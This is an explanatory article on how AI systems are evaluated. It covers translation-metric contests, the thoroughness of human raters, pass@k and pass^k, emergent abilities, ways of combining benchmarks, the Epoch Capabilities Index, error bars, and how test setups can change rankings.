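A metric's random errors largely cancel out when developers average its scores over many texts, but a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose that system A's translations are 2 points better than B's on average, and that on single texts the difference varies around this average with a standard deviation of 15 points. Metric P makes random errors in the difference with a standard deviation of 20 points. Metric Q's random errors are only half as large, but it favours B by 3 points, perhaps because B's wording tends to resemble the references. If the differences and errors follow normal distributions, the results are:

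| | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better translation of one text | 71% | 80% |
| Chance of picking the better system from 400 texts | 95% | 13% |

Metric Q is better for choosing between two translations but very poor for choosing between the two systems, so a developer needs to test a metric at the level at which she will use it. Longer texts also reduce random error. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* compared paragraphs of different lengths and found that metrics' segment-level accuracy tended to rise with the number of sentences, while their system-level accuracy did not appear to fall.

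### The contests of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, AI judges led at the system level, but three older metrics took the top places at the segment level: chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare embeddings. All three need a reference, and none was trained on human grades. They beat both the AI judges and the trained metrics that had done well in recent years.

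Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say that it needs further analysis. Several features of the contest could have contributed:

- The organisers deliberately chose texts that are hard to translate, including longer passages and transcripts of speech. The baseline COMET had learned from grades given between 2017 and 2019, mostly for easier material.
- The contest included languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri, for which trained metrics have few human grades to learn from.
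- To bring out the differences between systems, the organisers had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, and they used chrF to measure this. That avoids paying for ratings of near-identical translations, but it also keeps the texts on which chrF has most to go on.

The 2026 contest reversed the result. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the official scores for the eight translation directions that the organisers gave priority. A selection shows the pattern:

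| Metric | Type | Segment level (PDP) | System level (soft pairwise accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | AI judge without reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AI judge without reference | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Character counts | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, without reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

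AI judges now lead at both levels, even without a reference. But at the system level, chrF is only 0.034 behind the best judge and ahead of every trained metric in the table.

The 2025 and 2026 results don't show that AI judges became better at grading single translations, because the organisers changed the segment-level measure from accuracy with ties to PDP, and the languages and texts also changed. According to WMT (2026), raters now see three translations at once, which should make their comparisons more consistent. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, but any references in 2026 were machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference may favour the system that produced the original version. To separate the effects of these changes from any improvement in the judges, somebody would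 have to score both years' metrics on both years' data with both measures.

The fifth step, the significance test, shows which gaps in such a table could be due to chance. One common method is to randomly swap two metrics' scores on many of the translations and recalculate the gap between the metrics. After thousands of repetitions, researchers can see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Metrics that the test can't separate share a place in the ranking. A gap of 0.001, like the one between the two AI judges at the segment level, is almost certainly too small to matter.

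The Hunyuan team also reports that its own metric, TransRubric, beats the contest's winner, with a PDP of 0.744 to 0.736. TransRubric prompts Gemini 3.6 Flash to list each error with its type and severity before giving a score. The team reports no significance test for the comparison, which isn't quite fair because the contest's entrants submitted their scores before the human ratings were complete, while the team tested TransRubric after the results were out. At the system level, the plain Gemini judge did slightly better.

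### Uninformed metrics and planted errors

A metric can also score well in a meta-evaluation because the test is flawed. To detect such flaws, Lavie and colleagues included two "sentinel" metrics, one given only the source text and the other only the translation. Neither has the information needed to check whether the translation is faithful, so if either scores well, the test rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

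The source-only sentinel can learn which texts are hard to translate. If researchers pool all the translations and calculate one correlation, it will do quite well, because hard texts get lower ratings whichever system translates them. But within a single text, it gives every translation the same score, so it is right only about pairs that raters tie. If they tie 30% of pairs, its accuracy is 30%, and any metric that can't beat this figure has learned nothing about the differences between translations.

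The translation-only sentinel is harder to beat. Bad translations are often clumsy, so a metric can identify many of them without the source text. Some of this success is legitimate, because fluency is part of quality. But if a full metric scores barely higher than the sentinel, it may not be using the source text either.

Developers can use the same test on other tasks. A team checking an AI judge for a homework assistant could run the judge with the pupil's question removed. If its grades still match teachers' grades almost as often, it is probably grading the answers on style.

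Ordinary test texts also contain few examples of any one kind of error, so a metric can do well on average and still miss dangerous errors. Challenge sets address this by collecting cases that isolate one weakness, such as pairs of translations that differ only in the word "not", to check whether the metric prefers the right one. At WMT, independent teams build the sets, the contest's entrants score them with their metrics, and each team analyses the results for its own set. In 2025, the metrics gave credit to fluent but irrelevant text, showed systematic gender bias, behaved erratically on very poor or unusual translations, and agreed poorly with people on languages with little data. Challenge set results don't count towards the official ranking in 2026, so a buyer who looks only at the ranking won't see them.

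### How much the raters miss

All of these tests treat human ratings as the standard. WMT uses two main rating schemes. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks each error as minor or major and then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100, where 33 means flawed and 66 means good. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater also gives each error a category, but a formula calculates the score from the errors. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

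Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, checked how thorough such ratings are. They took English texts from WMT's 2024 contest with eight Russian translations of each, one by a person and seven by machines. Thirteen professional translators rated 3,976 translations with a new scheme, RATE, and had no time limit. A second group, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily translation training, used ESA.

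| | WMT's raters (ESA) | Second group (ESA) | Professionals (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per translation | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems that the scores could separate | 2 | 6 | 7 |

WMT's annotations covered 21% of the errors that the professionals found, while the professionals' annotations covered 90% of WMT's. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation counts a translation as fully covered if the other group marked no errors in it, and WMT's raters left many translations unmarked. The 21% also seems high because WMT's 0.65 errors are only 14% of the professionals' 4.66.

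*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with stricter matching, supports this. Several professionals independently rated 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests. WMT's raters had found 12.3% of the errors that a professional marked, and 61.9% of the errors the raters marked matched one of the professional's. The raters found more of the serious errors, but still only 26.6%, so taste alone doesn't explain the omissions.

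The main cause seems to be who did the rating and how long they took. The second group used the same scheme as WMT's raters and still marked five times as many errors, though its instructions also included extra examples. No group used both schemes, so the study can't measure the effect of RATE itself. It also covers only one language pair. Yandex, which ran the study, had a translation system in the comparison, but that system finished in the middle or lower half of most of the rankings, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

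The professionals are not a perfect standard either. In *Beyond Prompts*, one professional found an average of 46.8% of the errors another had marked. When they compared two translations of the same text by the errors in them, they agreed on the better one 75.3% of the time.

### What noisy ratings do to a metric's score

Random disagreement between raters limits how closely any metric can match a single rater's scores. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent. Even a perfect metric, which always gave the average of infinitely many raters, would correlate with a single rater at only √0.5, or about 0.71. That is still well above the 0.5 that a second rater reaches. A metric can therefore predict one rater better than another rater does simply because individual raters are inconsistent.

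In a study by the Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 when the team's metric, TransRubric, scored each translation ten times. The team concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, but it compared ten people with different standards to repeated runs of one system. Each run averaged the scores of the same two language models, whose biases recur every time.

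TransRubric also chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator and 61.3% for the best. Experts had produced the correct answers by revising and averaging the annotators' scores, which should have helped the annotators, but most still did little better than chance, probably because the translations were close in quality. With several ratings per translation, as in this study, a team can at least estimate how noisy its standard is. WMT collected two ESA ratings per translation in 2025 so that it could estimate this noise by entering one rater as if she were a metric.

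As with Arena's votes, random noise in the ratings usually doesn't change how the metrics rank, but errors that raters consistently overlook can. If hurried raters miss subtle changes of meaning, a metric that detects them will match the ratings less closely and score lower, while a metric that also misses them will look better than it is.

AI judges may already be better than professionals at locating translation errors. *Beyond Prompts* combined three language models into an evaluator called ORBIT-MC, which found 60.3% of the errors that a professional had marked. A second professional found fewer, with slightly lower precision, and cost about twenty times as much. But ORBIT-MC was worse at judging which of two translations had the less serious errors. It agreed with professionals 69.3% of the time, while they agreed with each other 75.3% of the time. The comparison probably favours ORBIT-MC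 slightly, because its developers chose parts of the design by testing them on the same translations.

### The weight of an error

Even when raters agree on every error, the ranking of translations can depend on the penalties for major and minor errors. In 2025, WMT's MQM scores deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In the 2026 contest, WMT used penalties of 10 and 2.5 to convert errors marked by an automatic system into a score out of 100. A major error therefore counted as much as five minor ones in 2025 and four in 2026. A translation with two major errors would rank below one with nine minor errors under the 2025 penalties (10 points deducted against 9), but above it under the 2026 penalties (20 against 22.5).

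RATE replaces the two levels with five, from barely noticeable to critical, and adds up the severities. The professionals also gave separate marks for accuracy and fluency. Popov, Negodin and colleagues could therefore score the same annotations in several ways:

| Translator | MQM penalty (lower is better) | Sum of severities (lower is better) | Accuracy | Fluency | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
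| Dubformer | 8.21 | 11.25 | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.27 | 12.56 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Human | 9.38 | 12.15 | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |

The human translator comes third by MQM penalty and accuracy, second by the sum of severities, and first by fluency and, very narrowly, by the mean. MQM favours the machines because most major errors concern meaning, where the machines did better. A publisher of novels might reasonably give fluency more weight than a maker of medical devices would. A metric trained on MQM scores inherits MQM's weights, so a developer should check that those weights suit the intended use before treating agreement with MQM scores as success.

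### Correcting a metric with a few ratings

Developers usually choose between a small number of human ratings and a large number of metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two in a method called prediction-powered evaluation. People rate two systems' translations of some texts, and the metric scores the translations of those texts and many more. The estimate of how far system A leads system B is

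λ × (metric's average lead on the unrated texts) + average of (raters' lead − λ × metric's lead) on the rated texts

where λ sets how much the metric counts. With λ = 1, suppose that the metric puts A ahead by 5 points on 10,000 unrated texts. On 200 rated texts, it puts A ahead by 4 points and the raters put A ahead by 1. The metric overstates A's lead by 3 points, so the estimate is 5 + (1 − 4) = 2.

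The human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 1. The combined estimate is higher because A's lead on the metric was one point smaller on the rated texts than on the others, which suggests that the sample was slightly unlucky for A. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased, because the bias appears in both terms and cancels. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count. A formula gives the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise, and this value also adjusts for differences in scale, such as a metric that runs from 0 to 1.

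How much the metric helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the raters' leads and the metric's leads on single texts. If there are far more unrated texts than rated ones, the method needs only 1 − ρ² times as many ratings for the same precision:

| Correlation of score differences | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.6 | 640 |
| 0.8 | 360 |

A correlation of 0.6 between the metric and human ratings reduces the number of ratings needed by 36% if there are many more unrated texts than rated ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the variance of the estimate falls by 18% instead of 36%.

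Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six WMT datasets and turned the saving into a measure for comparing metrics. They square the correlation for each pair of systems and average the results, so a metric that scores 0.4 saves about 40% of the ratings. They found that this measure separates metrics more clearly and ranks them more consistently than the usual system-level measures. But it is unsuitable for choosing a metric to use on its own, because squaring removes the sign, and a metric that always ranks the worse translation higher can get a high score. This is harmless within the method, where λ becomes negative and reverses the metric's rankings.

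The correction works only if the rated texts are a random sample of all the texts. If people rate only the texts on which systems differ most, as they did at WMT in 2025, the metric's bias on those texts may not match its bias on the rest. A developer using the method should draw the sample first and keep every text in it, including those on which the systems differ little.

The method also can't correct the raters' mistakes. If they hurry and overlook four errors in five, the estimate will reflect those hurried judgements, however precise it is. The time saved could instead go towards more careful rating. In a hundred hours, raters can produce about 10,600 ratings at 34 seconds each, or about 950 at the professionals' 6.3 minutes. With a metric whose score differences correlate with the professionals' at 0.6, those 950 ratings give an estimate as precise as nearly 1,500 would without the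 metric.

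## Turning item scores into a ranking of models

A metric that matches careful raters on every output is not enough to rank models. Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts each model gets, whether to give partial credit, and how to combine scores from different tasks, and each of these decisions can change which model ranks first.

### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose model A has a 0.7 probability of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves the same 6 of every 10 tasks and never solves the other 4. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For A, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998 and pass^5 is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. B scores 0.6 on both because it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task.

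| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

A programmer with automatic tests can run A five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 suits her. An airline whose software changes bookings without human review should look at pass^5, because every failure affects a customer. The airline could also learn which tasks B can't do and give those to its staff, which it couldn't do with A. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), pass@k became common through 2021 research on language models, and pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service.

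Developers estimate both from n recorded attempts at a task, c of them successful:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the second formula gives the share of those choices that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026) presents pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula gives 17% on average over many sets of ten attempts, but a single set can only give 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A reliable estimate requires many tasks, or far more than k attempts at each one.

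### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. They ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. From GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as searching the web and working with files, they used the 165 validation tasks. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

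They measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. If p were the true probability of success, model A would score 0.16 and model B would score 1, as would a model that always fails. Using only five runs makes inconsistent models look more consistent than they are, because a few runs often split unevenly by chance. A would average 0.33 instead of 0.16, and a model that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

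Even so, consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and the quality of agents' stated confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely rose on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. These results may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026, because the newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each benchmark used only one program to run the agents.

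*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes some of those newer models. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. On another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of tasks. The same failures recurred across attempts, so the low scores on that group come more from tasks the agents can't do than from inconsistency, a distinction that pass^k alone can't show.

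Companies have begun to advertise such scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never solved the other questions, to 92.5%, if it solved each of them four times out of five.

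Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all its measures separate and proposes that testers set a minimum for each one before the runs begin, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

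### Answers that must be right throughout

Exact match on a long answer works like pass^k, because one mistake spoils the whole. If a model gets each token right with the same probability and its errors are independent, a 20-token answer gives these results:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match rate | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

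The step from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the exact-match rate by 11 percentage points, and the slightly smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 70 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match rates might think the last model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had drawn attention to such jumps. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

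Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the metric. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores rose suddenly at the largest sizes. On the same outputs, token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the right answer, improved steadily.

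Small test sets add to the illusion. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.7 gets a 20-token answer entirely right about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the sudden abilities an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model rates the correct option highest and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps in multiple-choice grades disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

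The evidence from multiple choice is weaker than the evidence from arithmetic. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a Brier score can improve a lot while a model learns nothing about the questions. Suppose a question has four options and the score is the sum of the squared errors over all four. A model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average if the correct position is random. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, although it is also guessing. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could therefore come from smaller models becoming less overconfident.

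The same paper plots abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved, even under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds tasks on which performance still jumps after the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a third explanation, that many apparent new abilities come from models' use of examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language.

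Changing the metric does not make a jump unimportant. If one wrong digit sends a bank transfer to a stranger, partial credit is no use to the customer, and the rise from 12% to 82% is what matters to him. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it changes while exact match is still near zero. But the forecaster has to know in advance which smooth measure to watch and what level the task requires. Before its models' breakthroughs in mathematics, OpenAI did not know what level of loss they would require.

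### Averages and ranks

Most rankings combine many tasks, and in September 2026 the two leading models were close enough for the method to decide the winner. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) collected nine results from reasonably comparable tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9 | 55.8 |
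| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| OSWorld 2 (computer use) | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| LiveBench | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| AA-Briefcase (business tasks) | 1562 | 1662 |
| Arena WebDev | 1797 | 1762 |

Astra wins five of the nine tests. It also averages higher on the seven tests scored out of 100, by 67.3 to 64.4, but without Terminal-Bench Science and AutomationBench, Fable leads that average by 73.4 to 73.0. Fable also leads if all nine raw scores are averaged, because its 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase outweighs the differences on the other tests. Few people would average ratings with percentages, but averaging percentages alone has a milder form of the same problem, since ten points are easier to gain on some tests than on others.

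Artificial Analysis, which publishes a popular index of this kind, revised it twice within a week that month. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the original version. The company then added new tests and removed one on which models had become too good, and Fable's lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days later it added Terminal-Bench and its own version of AutomationBench, and the models tied at 53, although neither had changed.

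Ranks avoid the problem of scale. A benchmark can rank the models on each task and then order them by how often they beat one another, so that a win by one point counts as much as a win by 100. But Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that a new model can then change the order of the old ones. In their example, models X, Y and Z compete on nine tasks, and W joins later:

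| Number of tasks | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Without W, X and Y each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, and Z wins 7. Adding W brings Y to 19 wins and X to 16, so Y alone ranks first. (The paper gives X 17 wins, but its rankings imply 16.) The order of X, Y and Z relative to one another stays the same on every task. Y moves ahead of X only because it beats W on all nine tasks, while X beats W on six.

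No cleverer way of combining ranks can remove this weakness entirely. Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule for combining ranks can do all of the following:

- accept every possible set of rankings;
- put one model above another whenever all tasks do;
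- keep the order of two models independent of which other models take part;
- avoid letting a single task decide everything.

The theorem doesn't cover averages, and it doesn't show how often real rankings change, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the order of models differs between tasks. Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce without changing the order on any task. To produce these changes, they added weaker models to benchmarks that use ranks and replaced some correct answers with random ones in benchmarks that use averages. If half of a task's answers become random, all gaps between models on that task shrink by half, but the expected order stays the same.

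More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 for those that use ranks, though both figures probably include two artificial benchmarks at the extremes. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model moved by more than a third of the ranking. OpenLLM, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and one of its 100 models could move about 85 places.

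A program searched for these worst cases, and some of the "irrelevant" changes are arguably relevant. Randomizing nearly all of a task's answers almost removes the task, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a benchmark should weight all its tasks equally. But when Zhang and Hardt kept at least half the answers on every OpenLLM task, a model could still move about 45 places. If tasks rank models differently, the overall order depends on how someone chose to weight them, so a buyer with a particular use in mind is better off choosing her own weights.

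### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average also requires every model to take every test, which seldom happens. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, along the same S-shaped curve that Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings use, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. For two benchmarks with a slope of 2, the formula gives:

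| Capability C | Score if D = 2 | Score if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A model that scores 73% on the easier test and another that scores 27% on the harder one therefore get the same capability, 2.5, even if they have no test in common. The difficulties are estimated from models that took both tests. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Adding the same amount to every C and D wouldn't change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0. They also fix its slope at 1.

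They fitted 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. As a check, they compared models' estimated capability with the length of the tasks the models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. New benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

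Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale. After GPT-6 Astra's release, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put the model at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

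A single number can't show which tasks a model is good at. Lee also gives separate indices for mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, and for software, where it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. A software company that relied on the overall index would have picked the model that was weaker at software. Ho and colleagues had already found similar differences in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

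The formula breaks down further when the ranking includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. The formula can't produce both patterns with a single value of C for each person or model, so this version of the index uses four skills instead of one. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

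### Error bars and paired comparisons

Every score also depends on which questions are in the test. The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if developers drew a new set of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

Suppose one model answers 320 of 400 questions correctly and another answers 304. Their scores are 80% and 76%, with standard errors of 2.0 and 2.1 percentage points. If the models had taken different tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points. The gap would then be 4 points, plus or minus 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

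But both models answered the same questions, so a developer can compare them question by question:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 296 | 24 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 72 |

The gap comes entirely from the 32 questions that only one model got right. Scoring each question +1 if only the first model was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise gives an average of 16/400, or 4 points, as before. The variance of these scores is 32/400 − 0.04² = 0.0784, so the standard error is √(0.0784/400), or 1.4 points. The margin of error shrinks to 2.7 points, which is smaller than the gap, so the first model is clearly ahead. The margin shrinks because hard questions are hard for both models, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies paired tests to repeated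 runs of each task, which can show that a change made an agent more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others.

Published rankings seldom include margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), which covers a software benchmark, is an exception. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. The next three models scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, with margins of more than 6 points. Their ranges overlap with that of Opus 4.8, so Mercor's figures alone don't establish the order of places two to five, though a paired comparison might.

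Running the same questions again reduces a score's standard error only to the extent that the model's results vary between attempts. Making five attempts at each of 100 tasks, instead of one, would reduce model A's standard error from 4.6 to 2.0 points, because its results vary at random. Model B's would stay at 4.9, because it gets the same result each time it attempts a task. A developer who treated B's 500 results as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points and be far too confident in the score.

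The difficulty of the questions also affects how precisely a benchmark can compare models. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level but almost none elsewhere, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover more models but less precisely. On 1,000 equally hard questions, the standard error of the score is 1.6 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.4 points for one that scores 98%. But the estimate of the better model's capability is 3.6 times as uncertain, because a large gain in capability adds little to the score near the top of the S-shaped curve.

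### One model under several setups

Error bars cover chance but not differences in how testers run a model. Epoch AI's analysis of these differences, which The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes, found effects larger than the gaps between many leading models:

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on the same model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness settings | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 74% to 80% |
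| Agent software, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Up to 11 points |
| Agent software, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company running GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | Below 40% to about 80% |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain part of the first range, but not the last. Several companies may host the same downloadable model, and some cut off long answers, return empty ones or pass on settings incorrectly. Epoch AI found that hosts tended to run new models worse than established ones, so early tests of a new model, which attract the most attention, are the least reliable.

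Agent software, often called a scaffold, gives a model its tools and controls how the model uses them. A company that buys a model to use with its own scaffold should test the two together, because the public score was obtained with someone else's scaffold.

Testers must also decide how to score tasks that a model doesn't finish. Claude Fable 5 refused some requests for safety reasons, and testers could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If Opus solved half of those, allowing the fallback would raise Fable's score by four points. Including the fallback measures the product that customers get, while counting refusals as failures measures Fable 5 alone.

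OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, combined two such differences. IBTimes UK reports that Astra led by 5.5 points, but that its score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by 3.7 points, and zeros would have lowered it by the same amount. The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how long they reason. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals one step lower.

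The test setup alone can decide which model ranks first. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, but it used software adapted to OpenAI's models. thezvi reports that with the standard software, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The 100% shows that Astra can solve the whole test under favourable conditions, but it can't be compared with Fable's 79%, because Fable might also do better with software adapted to it.

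## Checking scores against results in real use

A model can lead every ranking and still make no difference to the people who use it. To find out whether a better score means a better result, somebody has to measure the result, ideally in a trial. The company that wants a homework assistant could run one in three steps:

1. Name the outcome in advance, such as pupils' marks at the end of term on a test they take without the assistant.
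2. Assign pupils at random to the current model or to a new one with a higher benchmark score.
3. Compare the two groups' average marks.

A company that picks the outcome after seeing the results will probably find an improvement somewhere. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% significance level, two identical models have a 64% chance of differing "significantly" on at least one. Random assignment matters because keen pupils might otherwise be the first to try the new model, and they would get better marks with either model.

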